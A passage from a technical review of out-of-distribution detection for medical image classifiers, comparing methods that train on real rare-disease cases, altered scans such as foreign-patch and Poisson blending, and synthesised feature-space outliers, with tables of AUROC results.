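| 34 | 483 | 77.4 |
| 51 | 768 | 78.7 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 79.4 |

Using 17 conditions was barely better than using none, and performance improved most between 17 and 34. Roy and colleagues note that performance had not levelled off at 68 and suggest that more conditions and cases might improve it further. The last increase in conditions added less than one point, though, so the remaining gains may be small.

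The experiment doesn't show whether variety or quantity made the difference, because the number of conditions rose fourfold, from 17 to 68, while the number of cases rose almost fivefold. Hendrycks and colleagues' test with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes probably had the same problem. A better comparison would hold the total at 230 cases and draw them from either 17 conditions or 68. A hospital would then know whether to look for more patients with the rare diseases it already has on file or for a few patients with each of many new ones.

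### A few retinal scans per disease

Researchers in most fields can't assemble expert-labelled examples of 68 rare conditions. In *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023) tested how much a handful of outlier scans can help. OCT (optical coherence tomography) produces cross-sectional images of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Their classifier separated healthy retinas from three stages of age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a leading cause of blindness. One stage is wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and fluid often collects in the retina.

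The outliers showed diabetic macular oedema, retinal vein occlusion or Stargardt disease. The first two mainly cause fluid to build up, while Stargardt disease is an inherited disorder that resembles a dry form of late AMD. Diabetic macular oedema and retinal vein occlusion are not especially rare, so the study is mainly about using very few images.

The researchers trained the network on 2,343 ID scans and between one and 16 scans of each outlier disease. For the outliers, they used either the uniform target of standard outlier exposure or a single reject class. About half of the training batches included outliers, so training reused the same few scans many times, with random changes such as rotation and added noise. They repeated each experiment with five different selections of outlier scans.

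They also compared several ways of scoring a scan. The most reliable was cosine distance, which compares the direction of the network's feature vector with the average direction for each ID class:

S(x) = 1 − max over classes of [ v·m_c / (|v| |m_c|) ]

Here v is the feature vector of scan x and m_c is the centre of class c. For example, two classes might have centres (1, 0) and (0, 1). A scan with features (9, 1) points almost exactly towards the first centre, so its distance is about 0.01. A scan with features (1, 1) points midway between the two and has a distance of 0.29. A scan with features (5, 5) has the same distance, because the length of the vector doesn't matter.

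The table gives AUROC for networks trained with a reject class and scored in two ways. The network with no exposed scans is an ordinary classifier. The test used equal numbers of the three outlier diseases.

| Exposed scans per disease | Reject-class probability (%) | Cosine distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 85.1 |
| 1 | 85.2 | 88.3 |
| 4 | 93.5 | 91.1 |
| 8 | 96.4 | 93.7 |

When Araújo and colleagues scored the ordinary classifier by entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable, its AUROC was 70.6%. Switching to cosine distance raised this by 14.5 points without using any outliers. Training with a total of 24 outlier scans added another 8.6 points, bringing it to 93.7%, and the reject-class probability did even better with the same scans. Accuracy on AMD hardly changed.

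The gap between the two training methods also depended on the score. With four scans per disease, the uniform target reached 80.0% when scored by entropy, compared with 93.5% for the reject class. With cosine distance, the uniform target reached 90.1% and the reject class 91.1%. Both methods had improved the network's features, but scoring by entropy used them poorly.

Outlier scans were also more useful for training than for tuning. The researchers used 300 of them to choose the settings for ODIN, a detector that had done well on chest X-rays in Berger and colleagues' work. ODIN's best AUROC was 85.0%, no better than that of the ordinary classifier with cosine distance. Training with just 12 outlier scans, four per disease, did much better.

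### Diseases left out of training

Apart from the first row, the figures in that table are for diseases the network had seen in training, although the test scans were new. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022), a paper on detecting anomalies from one or ten labelled examples, makes this distinction explicit by defining two settings. In the general setting, the examples come from any of the anomaly classes in the test. In the hard setting, they come from one class and the test contains only the others.

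Araújo and colleagues' results were much worse in the hard setting. Exposing the network only to Stargardt disease changed detection of diabetic macular oedema, relative to no exposure, by −3.4% to +1.0% with the uniform target and by +0.5% to +3.3% with the reject class. Exposing it only to diabetic macular oedema changed detection of Stargardt disease by −3.5% to +2.2% across both methods. Adding more scans of the same disease didn't help.

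Their explanation is that wet AMD was the only ID class with fluid in the retina, so an ordinary classifier learns that fluid means wet AMD. It then confidently diagnoses wet AMD in patients with diabetic macular oedema or retinal vein occlusion. Training on a few scans of either disease can correct this mistake by teaching the network that other diseases also cause fluid. Stargardt scans can't correct it because they show no fluid.

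This seems to contradict the dermatology study, in which exposure did improve detection of unseen conditions. The number of diseases may explain the difference. Seventeen rare skin conditions raised AUROC by only one point, while 34 improved it clearly. In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, adjusting detectors on one unseen chest disease didn't help them recognise three others. A network trained on one disease learns the signs of that disease, but a set of dozens is more likely to include one that shares a sign with the next unseen disease. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish a minimum number of diseases.

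A method can also try to get more variety out of the same examples. *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that existing methods generalise poorly because they treat the known anomalies as one uniform group. Its method simulates several distributions of anomalies from the few examples and trains one model on all of them. This improved detection of seen and unseen anomalies across nine datasets. The result fits the finding that separate outputs for rare skin conditions worked better than one reject class. However, simulation can't supply a sign of disease that none of the examples contains.

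### Unusual views of the heart

Many outliers come from ordinary work. During a heart ultrasound, the operator records many short videos, and some are blurred, switch between views or show a view that the software doesn't cover. *Automated echocardiography view classification and quality assessment with recognition of unknown views* tested whether such videos could improve a classifier of ten standard views. The training data contained 2,701 videos of known views and 244 of these outliers, which the researchers put in a single reject class because they had no finer labels.

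Their ordinary classifier, which scored each video by its highest logit, recognised unknown views with an AUROC of 82.7%. Training with the extra class raised this to 86.9%, while accuracy on the known views barely changed (93.2% before, 93.5% after). Overall accuracy, which counts both correct views and correctly rejected videos, rose only from 84.9% to 85.8%.

The best score ignored the reject output and again used the highest logit among the ten known views. A score based on the share of probability given to the known views did worse, at 85.2%, mainly because it missed more videos that switched between views. The researchers suggest that the network divides the probability for such a video between two known views, so their total stays high. As with the retinal scans, training on outliers improved the network in ways that its reject output didn't fully reflect.

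Nearly all the improvement came from views outside the standard ten. The ordinary classifier had often mistaken unfamiliar views from below the ribs for the standard views taken from the same place, which share many features. However, the training outliers had no detailed labels and came from one of the two hospitals that supplied the test videos, so the test probably included kinds of view the network had seen in training. The researchers warn that performance may be worse on new kinds of outlier and suggest the ordinary classifier's result as a plausible lower limit. They didn't test this by leaving one kind of view out of training.

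### Held-out diseases in a 2026 study

Recent work confirms that unseen diseases are hard to detect when the training outliers are photographs. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) trained a classifier on 16 retinal conditions and tested it on 24 others, using everyday photographs from ImageNet-100 as the training outliers. Standard outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 53.6% on the unseen conditions, close to chance. Their own method did best of the six tested, at 59.9%, although it separated everyday photographs from retinal images perfectly. On unseen skin lesions, standard outlier exposure scored 44.8%, which is worse than chance.

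These figures are far below the 79.4% that the HOD loss achieved on unseen skin conditions, but the comparison isn't fair. The retinal classifier had only 846 training images, while the dermatology network had 8,854 common cases, and the images and diseases were different. Anudeep and Sundaresan didn't test the HOD loss because they focused on methods published since 2022. The retinal collection would suit a direct comparison, since a developer could train on some of the 24 held-out conditions as outliers and test on the rest.

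Anudeep and Sundaresan also object to the HOD approach itself because, in their view, using rare diseases as outliers reduces OOD detection to recognising new diseases and neglects other problems, such as damaged images and unfamiliar equipment. The retinal OCT results support this concern, as they show that a network can learn to reject three diseases and still accept a different kind of image. Araújo and colleagues also tested colour photographs of the retina, which look nothing like OCT scans. With four exposed scans per disease, the reject-class probability gave an AUROC of only 67.1% on these photographs, while cosine distance gave 99.2%.

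### What the rare cases cost

Every rare case used for training is one fewer for testing. Roy and colleagues had 3,130 rare cases but trained on only 1,111, because they needed the rest to choose settings and measure performance. A hospital with 60 rare cases would struggle to divide them this way, but it could train on one group of diseases, test on the others and repeat with different groups. *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) does something similar with several datasets, including endoscopy images, training on each anomaly class in turn and testing on the rest. The paper excluded some classes with only one to five examples as too small for training. Roy and colleagues could keep conditions with one or two cases because these were part of a much larger group.

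Using a disease as an outlier also means that the network won't learn to diagnose it. Anudeep and Sundaresan instead treat the rarest conditions in their training data as classes to recognise. Their method combines three classifiers, which give different weight to common and rare conditions, with a separate two-class detector for outliers. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work in which balancing the classes and learning from a few examples did little for rare skin conditions, so they may lose little by not trying to diagnose them. They set the cutoff between outliers and classes at 100 cases. If a hospital later collects enough cases of a disease to make it a class, it has to remove that disease from the outlier set and retrain the network, because otherwise training would penalise the correct diagnosis.

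The most serious problem is that the outlier set can seem to cover more diseases than it does. A rare disease can enter the set only if a doctor has recognised it and recorded the diagnosis. A disease that doctors at the hospital tend to miss will be absent, and its scans may be labelled as a common disease in the ID data, which trains the network to accept them. Testing on other diagnosed cases won't reveal this problem. Cosine distance offers some protection because it measures how far a scan is from the known classes and doesn't depend only on a reject output. But it can't correct wrong labels in the ID data, and mislabelled scans would help define what counts as normal for the class they were assigned to.

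## Making outliers by altering ordinary medical images

A hospital with no rare cases to spare can make outliers by altering some of the scans it used to train its classifier. This gives a developer as many outliers as training needs, all from the right scanner and showing the right part of the body. The alteration must change the content enough that the image is no longer in-distribution, without leaving the same artificial mark, such as a sharp edge or a noise pattern, on every image. Otherwise, the network can minimise its loss by detecting the mark instead of learning what a normal scan looks like.

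### Blending in a patch from a second scan

Healthy people's anatomy varies, so tissue that is normal in one person can be out of place in another. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation*, used this variation to make outliers from healthy scans alone. Foreign patch interpolation (FPI) starts with two normal scans, A and B. It picks a random square, between 10% and 40% as wide as the image, and draws a random blending factor α between 0 and 1. Inside the square, it replaces each pixel of A with a mixture of the pixels at the same position in both scans:

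A′ = (1 − α) × A + α × B

The network receives the altered scan and has to estimate α at every pixel. The target is α inside the square and zero elsewhere. (It is also zero where A and B are identical, such as the black background, because blending changes nothing there.)

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.40 in A and 0.80 in B, and α is 0.25. The new brightness is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50, and the target is 0.25. If the network outputs 0.10, the loss for this pixel is

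−0.25 × ln 0.10 − 0.75 × ln 0.90 = 0.65

The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the output is 0.25, and rises to 1.75 when the output is 0.90. The network therefore has to estimate how foreign the pixel is, not just whether it was altered.

The network can't determine α from the brightness of 0.50 alone, because a pixel of 0.60 in B with an α of 0.5 would have given the same result. To tell these cases apart, the network has to work out from the surrounding tissue what should be there, which requires some knowledge of normal anatomy.

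Tan and colleagues also tried two easier versions of the task on brain scans. In one, α was always 0 or 1, so the patch either replaced the tissue completely or changed nothing. In the other, α varied but the target was 1 for every altered pixel. Networks trained on either version could not detect other kinds of anomaly effectively. The second version may have failed partly because of contamination. A patch with α = 0.02 is almost identical to the original healthy tissue, yet training penalised the network for treating it as normal.

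Unlike the classifiers in standard outlier exposure, an FPI network makes no diagnosis. A hospital would therefore run it alongside its classifier and use the estimated α as the OOD score, either for each pixel or combined over the whole scan.

The researchers tested FPI on artificial anomalies and on real lesions. To make the artificial ones, they altered a sphere inside each healthy scan by changing its brightness, adding noise, distorting it, or filling it with shifted or mirrored tissue. The real lesions came from DeepLesion, a collection of CT scans from 4,427 patients. For that test, the network trained on 270,561 slices with no marked lesion. The table gives AUROC for whole scans in the first two rows and for single slices in the third. The last column shows the best result from several other methods that also trained only on normal images. Most of these methods try to reproduce an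 image and treat a poor copy as a sign of abnormality.

| Test | FPI (%) | Best alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, artificial anomalies | 93.2 | 50.6 |
| Abdominal CT, artificial anomalies | 80.3 | 56.5 |
| CT slices, real lesions | 64.8 | 50.1 |

FPI was the only one of these methods to do much better than chance, but it was far less reliable on real lesions than on artificial anomalies. Some of the errors may come from the labels, since radiologists don't mark every lesion, so some "normal" slices probably contain one. Still, the same kind of network trained on marked real lesions was much better at locating them, with an AUROC of 92.3% for picking out lesion pixels, compared with 70.1% for FPI.

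### Hiding the edge of the patch

If scan B is brighter than scan A, or the patient lay in a different position, the pasted square has an obvious outline. The network can then detect the patch from its sharp edges, which many real diseases don't have. *Detecting Outliers with Poisson Image Interpolation* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Poisson blending, a photo-editing technique that copies the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels instead of the brightness values themselves.

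In a row of five pixels, for example, the patch might be the middle three. B's values in this row are 120, 120, 140, 120 and 120, and A's values on either side of the patch are 50 and 58. Pasting B's values directly would create jumps of 70 and 62 at the edges. Poisson blending keeps the two ends at 50 and 58 and chooses patch values so that the steps between neighbouring pixels are as close as possible, in squared difference, to B's steps (0, +20, −20 and 0). B's steps add up to 0 but the new ones must add up to 8, so the method adds 2 to each of the four. The blended patch is 52, 74, 56, which keeps the bright spot from B and leaves a jump of only 2 at each edge.

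Poisson image interpolation (PII) adds the blending factor α to this technique. For each pair of neighbouring pixels, it multiplies A's step by 1 − α and B's step by α, then keeps the result with the larger magnitude. The network still has to estimate α at each pixel.

Tan and colleagues tested PII on chest X-rays from the NIH collection, with healthy chests as the normal class and 14 conditions as anomalies. They also tested it on ultrasound videos of fetal hearts, where the anomalies were hearts with an underdeveloped left side and healthy hearts seen from a different view. They reported average precision, a close equivalent of AUPR, so random guessing would score about the share of anomalies in the test set. Deep SVDD is a one-class method trained only on normal images.

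| Test | Share of anomalies (%) | Deep SVDD (%) | FPI (%) | PII (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men | 56.1 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 69.0 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 57.9 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 70.3 |
| Fetal heart, four-chamber view | 61.4 | 68.5 | 65.8 | 72.3 |
| Fetal heart, three-vessel view | 52.1 | 89.3 | 71.0 | 92.9 |

On chest X-rays, FPI did no better than guessing, while PII scored about 12 to 13 points higher. The two methods differ only in how they blend the patch into the image, so the change in blending produced this gain, although PII was still a weak detector. The 92.9% on fetal hearts is less informative, because that test had only 73 short clips and some of the anomalies were just clips showing the wrong view.

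Smoothing the patch's outline is a simpler way to hide the edge. In *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge*, Naval Marimont and Tarroni (2023) made α rise gradually from zero at the patch's border to its full value in the middle. They also replaced box-shaped patches with a mixture of boxes, spheres and irregular blobs. They made the blobs by simulating a round brush moving at random through three-dimensional space.

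Their experiments on abdominal CT suggest that networks rely on edges. A network trained on sharp-edged boxes located artificial anomalies with an average precision of 84.5%, which fell to 74.0% when the researchers added anomalies with smooth edges to the test. Training on both kinds of edge at first lowered the figure further, to 68.1%, because the network got worse at finding sharp-edged anomalies, although it improved on more difficult ones. Varying the training shapes raised the two networks' scores to 81.7% and 72.1%, and averaging their outputs gave 88.1%. After the researchers doubled the size of the patches, the network trained on both kinds of edge overtook the other, and together they reached 94.0%.

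Many of the test anomalies also had sharp edges, so a network could still score well by finding edges. The smoother patches might have done better from the start in a test on real diseases.

### The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge

A developer who invents both the training anomalies and the test anomalies can easily make them too similar. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD), a competition first held in 2020, avoids this by keeping its test anomalies secret. As *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) describes, teams received 800 brain MRI scans of healthy young adults and 550 abdominal CT scans of people aged 50 or over, with no examples of anomalies. They submitted software that scored each scan in one task and each pixel in the other, and the organisers ran it on the hidden test scans.

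The test included some natural abnormalities, but the organisers made most of the anomalies themselves. Some of these affected the whole scan, such as missing slices, heavy blurring or slight deformation. Others were local, such as added tumours, shuffled pixels or a picture of a gorilla inserted into the brain.

FPI won both tasks. On whole brain scans, its average precision was 96.2%, against 87.3% for the runner-up. On whole abdominal scans it had no advantage, as five of the eight teams scored between 86.1% and 87.6%. Finding the abnormal pixels was much harder, and FPI won with 44.9% on brains and 39.4% on abdomens. The runner-up in this task also used artificial anomalies, combining a network trained to find them with one that reconstructed the scan.

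The methods found whole-scan anomalies more easily than local ones. In some categories of severe damage, the best method caught 95% of the anomalies without flagging any normal scans. But in most categories, especially local anomalies and medical conditions, a doctor who wanted to catch 95% of the anomalies would still have had to inspect more than half the scans. Zimmerer and colleagues conclude that a doctor could spot badly damaged scans without help, and that the benefit is unclear for the cases that matter most medically.

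They also consider whether methods trained on artificial anomalies won because their training resembled the test. They note that these methods also did best on natural anomalies. But in a separate check with only simple spheres and cubes of random brightness, the team that won the full test also came first. Such shapes are therefore convenient for comparing methods during development, but the result also suggests that the full ranking partly reflected a skill similar to detecting them.

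Methods trained on artificial anomalies won again in 2021 and 2022. In 2022, Naval Marimont and Tarroni came first on whole scans for both body parts and first overall on pixels, but fourth on brain pixels. They suspect the brain result was weaker because they had tuned their method only on abdominal scans.

*Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) describes the method that came second on whole scans in the 2022 MOOD challenge. It uses each scan's histogram of brightness values and trains no neural network. Its developers also rebuilt the winning method and tested it on their own benchmark, which has a wider range of changes in appearance and content. On CT, the winning method's AUROC was only 56%. They argue that MOOD consists mainly of artificial anomalies made with known types of alteration, so success there may not carry over. They had an interest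 in this conclusion because their own method did well on both tests, but 56% is close to chance.

*Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* (2024), the organisers' plan for that year's competition, similarly reports that methods in the 2020 to 2023 editions often struggled with clinically relevant anomalies. The organisers had responded by adding more of these anomalies to the test and scoring whole abnormal objects instead of separate pixels. Performance on medical conditions had improved, but they still saw "significant room for improvement to achieve clinical relevance".

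### Corrupting the whole image

Altered images can also serve as outliers for training the classifier itself. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used the energy margins described earlier, which give ID images a low energy and outliers a high one, but they made every outlier by severely corrupting a training image. At each training step they chose one of two corruptions at random. The first applied AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, at very high strength, then cut the result into 16 tiles and shuffled them. The second replaced every pixel with a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a square around it, 9 to 19 pixels wide.

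They also gave the network extra inliers, which are additional examples it should accept. These could be either mildly altered images, for instance flipped or with slightly different colours, or feature vectors sampled from the fringe of each known class in the network's feature space. The researchers could also draw outliers from this fringe, so they compared several pairings of inliers and outliers on a skin-lesion classifier. The table gives the average AUROC over eight sets of test outliers.

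| Extra inliers | Outliers | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly altered images | None | 71.3 |
| Feature-space samples | None | 72.2 |
| Mildly altered images | Feature-space samples | 61.5 |
| Mildly altered images | Corrupted images | 77.3 |
| Feature-space samples | Corrupted images | 91.8 |

Feature-space inliers were of little use without outliers. Training on them lowers the energy on unusual members of the known classes, but nothing raises it elsewhere, so the network tends to accept too many inputs as belonging to those classes. Adding corrupted images counters this because training raises the energy on them. The researchers left out the remaining pairing because it would have trained the network to give both low and high energy to samples from the same edge of the known classes.

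How much better corrupted images work as outliers than feature-space samples depends on the inliers. The gap between 61.5% and 77.3% nearly disappeared when the researchers used AugMix at ordinary strength to make the mildly altered images. Feature-space outliers then averaged 77.1% on the same eight tests, and corrupted images averaged 77.9%. The more reliable finding is that corrupted images worked best when the extra inliers came from feature space.

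The averages also don't show which kinds of unfamiliar image the detector was good at spotting. Five of the eight test sets were entirely different kinds of image, such as knee X-rays and retinal photographs, two showed healthy skin, and only one contained skin diseases absent from training. The next table reports results for different kinds of image and for unseen classes separately, covering six of the study's ten classifiers. "Best alternative" is the highest score among five other detectors, including G-ODIN, which uses no outliers.

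| ID data | Other kinds of image: corrupted images with feature-space inliers (%) | Other kinds of image: best alternative (%) | Unseen classes: corrupted images with feature-space inliers (%) | Unseen classes: best alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 97.1 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Colorectal tissue | 99.9 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 86.4 |
| Colorectal tissue, 28×28 pixels | 98.9 | 96.1 | 71.2 | 71.7 |
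| Blood cells, 28×28 pixels | 99.7 | 96.2 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Retinal OCT, 28×28 pixels | 99.6 | 94.4 | 78.9 | 75.2 |
| Abdominal organs on CT, 28×28 pixels | 99.7 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 89.9 |

The method was almost perfect at rejecting other kinds of image, but its results on unseen classes ranged from 71.2% to 98.1%. The highest result came from abdominal CT, where the unseen classes were different organs. On full-size colorectal slides, one of the three unseen classes was plain background, which is presumably easy to tell from tissue.

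Even the 83.1% for skin lesions overstates how well the detector recognised new diseases, because it averages three tests, two of which used pictures of healthy skin. On the unseen diseases alone, the AUROC was 74.0%, compared with 75.0% for the version with feature-space outliers and no corrupted images. Shuffled tiles and distorted textures therefore helped a lot in rejecting an X-ray sent to a skin classifier, but they gave no advantage on unseen diseases, the test closest to a dermatologist's problem.

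### Why noise failed when other alterations worked

The successes of FPI and corrupted images are consistent with the failure of noised images in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2018 experiments. Added noise leaves a similar fine-grained pattern on every image, which the network can detect in a small area without using what the picture shows. The version of FPI in which α was always 0 or 1 failed in much the same way, even though its patches contained real tissue. Artificial outliers can therefore be too easy to detect, whether they come from noise or from real scans.

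The alterations that worked better gave the network fewer shortcuts. FPI varies the strength of the change and requires the network to estimate it, Poisson blending removes the outline, and irregular shapes prevent the network from relying on box detection. The corruptions in *Know Your Space* are much cruder, and a jigsaw leaves visible seams. They probably work against other kinds of image because the network can learn from shuffled or distorted skin images to detect when the usual layout and texture are missing, as they are in a knee X-ray. This would probably help less with an unseen skin disease, since its images keep nearly all of that layout and texture.

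This also explains why one method can look excellent in one study and poor in another. The network can use a telltale artefact from the training anomalies when the test anomalies share it, but not when they are real lesions with soft edges.

### When an altered image is still in-distribution

An alteration doesn't make an outlier if the classifier should still give the same diagnosis with the same confidence. Using such an image as an outlier contaminates the outlier data. For example, a mirrored photograph of a mole is still an ordinary photograph, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side. Either someone flipped the image or the patient has a rare condition, and a hospital would want to know in both cases.

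The same corruption can therefore produce an outlier for one classifier and a normal image for another:

- A jigsaw destroys the anatomy of a chest X-ray. Tissue on a microscope slide has no fixed layout, so each shuffled tile still shows ordinary tissue and the seams may be the main thing left to learn.
- Inversion swaps light and dark. Some X-ray systems store images with bones dark instead of light, so an inverted X-ray is an outlier only if the training data contained none like it.
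- A mosaic replaces each block of pixels with its average colour. A coarse one can erase a small lung nodule but leave an enlarged heart easy to see, so the image may still be good enough to diagnose one condition but not the other.

Adding AugMix images as extra inliers can greatly improve or worsen detection. Narayanaswamy and colleagues compared detectors trained on corrupted outliers with and without these inliers. On full-size colorectal slides, adding them cut the AUROC for detecting other kinds of image from 98.7% to 59.0%. On one set of abdominal CT images, it raised the AUROC from 70.2% to 96.2%. The researchers warn that training a network to accept altered images can make it accept too much, but this doesn't explain why detection improved on the CT images. A change that is harmless for one type of scan may therefore worsen detection on another.

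Patch methods can contaminate the outlier data when the classifier already recognises some diseases. If scan B has a lung nodule, the patch may carry it into scan A. The result could be a believable X-ray of a patient with a nodule, which the classifier should diagnose, but the patch's training target marks it as foreign. Training the patch network only on healthy scans avoids this, but the network would probably then flag known diseases as well as unknown ones. It could help a radiologist look for abnormalities of any kind, but it couldn't identify which abnormal scans the classifier is suited to diagnose. For that, a developer would need to train it on scans with known diseases and keep the lesions out of the patches.

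### Local defects and diffuse disease

FPI teaches a network to find tissue that doesn't match its surroundings, so it suits a tumour in an otherwise normal organ. But scarring can spread through both lungs, and Alzheimer's disease can shrink much of the brain. In scans of these patients, each region may match those around it, so the network would have to compare the patient with other people to detect the disease.

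Making the patch bigger doesn't solve this. If the patch covered the entire image and α were 1, the altered scan would be scan B, a healthy scan with a target of 1 at every pixel. If the patch covered nearly all of the image, the network could just as reasonably mark the remaining rim of scan A as the foreign part. Naval Marimont and Tarroni kept their patches smaller than the scan partly for this reason.

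Methods in the MOOD challenge did find whole-scan anomalies easier to detect than local ones, but the easiest of those anomalies were failures such as missing slices, which change a scan far more than early scarring does. Tan and colleagues also show that an FPI network responds strongly to a blurred or rotated scan, so it can detect some changes to the whole image. We can't infer much from either result about how well these methods detect a subtle disease that leaves the anatomy in place. The chest X-ray tests of PII combined all 14 conditions into a single score, so they don't show whether the method missed diffuse diseases more often than local ones.

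A developer could try to imitate diffuse disease directly, for example by adding a fine net of scar-like lines throughout both lungs. This would require knowing what the disease looks like, and the network might learn to detect the drawn lines instead of the scarring. *Confidence-Aware and Self-supervised Image Anomaly Localisation* (2023) notes that detectors trained on artificial anomalies still do worse than those trained on real outliers. One reason may be that real cases avoid both problems.

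## Generating outliers with feature-space sampling and generative models

A developer can sample outliers from a model of the training data instead of altering scans by fixed rules. Some methods sample in the classifier's feature space without producing images, while others use an image generator to turn each sample into an image. Both approaches have improved detection on everyday photographs without a separate outlier collection. However, they need either many ID images or a generator trained on a wide range of relevant images, and both are often scarce in medicine.

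### Sampling unlikely feature vectors

The input to a classifier's last layer is a feature vector, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. If there are 512 features, each image is a point in a 512-dimensional feature space, and images of the same class tend to form a cluster. A colour image of 224×224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the features are much easier to model than the pixels.

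Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, used this space to make outliers from ID data alone. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), repeats four steps during training:

1. Fit a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to the feature vectors of each class. Each class has its own centre, but all classes share one covariance matrix, which describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together.
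2. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each Gaussian.
3. Keep the least likely vector from each class as a virtual outlier.
4. Train the network to give virtual outliers a high energy and real images a low one.

Suppose the skin classifier from earlier had only two features. Its moles are centred on (2, 1), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, and the features are uncorrelated. The likelihood of a vector v then depends only on its squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations:

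d² = ((v₁ − 2) / 1)² + ((v₂ − 1) / 0.5)²

For draws of (2.5, 1.25), (5, 1) and (2, 2.75), d² is 0.5, 9 and 12.25. VOS would keep the third because its d² is the largest. The second is further from the centre in ordinary distance, but moles vary more in that direction. With 10,000 draws, the least likely one would typically be about 4.3 standard deviations from the centre.

The last layer turns the chosen vector into logits, and training raises the energy computed from them. A small additional network converts energy into a probability that the input is in-distribution, so VOS has no energy margins to tune.

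Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detection, in which a network finds and labels each object in a photograph. They trained it on 20 kinds of object and tested it on photographs that contained none of them. VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for the energy score without outliers and 90.2% for outlier exposure with real photographs. Using random noise as the outlier vectors gave 86.0%, so almost half of VOS's gain over the energy score didn't require outliers near the known classes. Adding noise to real feature vectors gave only 68.0%, perhaps because many of the resulting vectors were still close to real data. Training a reject class on the virtual outliers gave 85.3%.

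### Finding the edge of the data

A Gaussian suits a class that forms one rounded cluster. But photographs of melanoma might form two clusters, one from close-ups and one from pictures of a whole arm. The Gaussian's centre would then fall in the gap between them, and VOS would treat that empty region as typical of melanoma.

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) avoids this assumption. Its method, NPOS, scales every feature vector to the same length and measures the distance from each to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large distance suggests the image is at the edge of the data. NPOS adds random noise to each edge vector several times and keeps the result furthest from its own k-th nearest neighbour.

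In tests using CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, NPOS missed 5.8% of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, while VOS missed 19.2%. A nearest-neighbour detector trained without outliers missed 17.9%.

An image at the edge of the data can still be a valid example, such as a mole with an unusual colour. Noise can also move its feature vector towards those of other training images. *OVOR* (2024), a paper on teaching a network new classes in sequence, points out that NPOS can place outliers inside the training data. Contamination can therefore occur even without outside images.

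Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a check against it and argue that Gaussian noise explores too little of the feature space. Their method, HamOS, starts at the midpoint between two neighbouring classes and produces a chain of outliers, each generated from the last. In each round, it gives the current point a random push, and the point then moves like a ball on a surface that slopes down away from both classes.

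The slope depends on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in each class, averaged across classes, and the method favours moves that increase this average. It rejects a move if the new point looks much more like ID data than the starting midpoint did. The chain therefore includes both mild and extreme outliers. Li and Zhang report that HamOS improved FPR95 over competing methods by 27% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100.

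### Similar classes and small classes

Unseen diseases often resemble known ones. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for outliers that resemble known classes. It takes a randomly weighted average of the feature vectors of two images from different classes and treats the result as an outlier.

BootOOD relies on a pattern that often appears late in training, when the classes spread out evenly around a common centre. A point halfway between two classes is then closer to the centre than the classes themselves. With three classes, which form an equilateral triangle, the halfway point is half as far from the centre as the classes are. With 100 classes, it is about 70% as far. BootOOD trains the network to place mixtures closer to the centre than real images, which gives a detector another way to separate them.

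On near-OOD tests, BootOOD's AUROC was 92.4% for CIFAR-10, 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and 84.2% for ImageNet-200. This was over four points higher than MSP's OpenOOD v1.5 result on CIFAR-10, but only about one point higher on ImageNet-200. Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beat outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, but outlier exposure scored 88.3% on that dataset in OpenOOD v1.5.

The best way to score an image also changed with the dataset. The length of the feature vector worked best on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it gave an AUROC of 43.1%, worse than chance. The researchers chose a score for each dataset using only ID data. Because ID data can't directly show how well a score detects outliers, a hospital without test outliers could easily choose a poor one.

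*VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses classes with few examples. It uses versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. The smallest CIFAR-100 class has about five images.

Their method scales all feature vectors to length 1, so only direction matters. For each class it estimates a mean direction μ and a concentration κ, which is larger when the class is more tightly clustered. It then builds an outlier z from

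t = 1 − ξ / (2κ)

z = tμ + √(1 − t²) × v

Here v is a random direction perpendicular to μ, and ξ sets how far the outlier lies from the class centre. The method draws ξ from between two and three standard deviations above its average for class members. With 128 features and κ = 500, typical class members would be about 29 degrees from the mean direction and the outliers 33 to 34 degrees. The method generates the same number of outliers for every class, however few images the class has.

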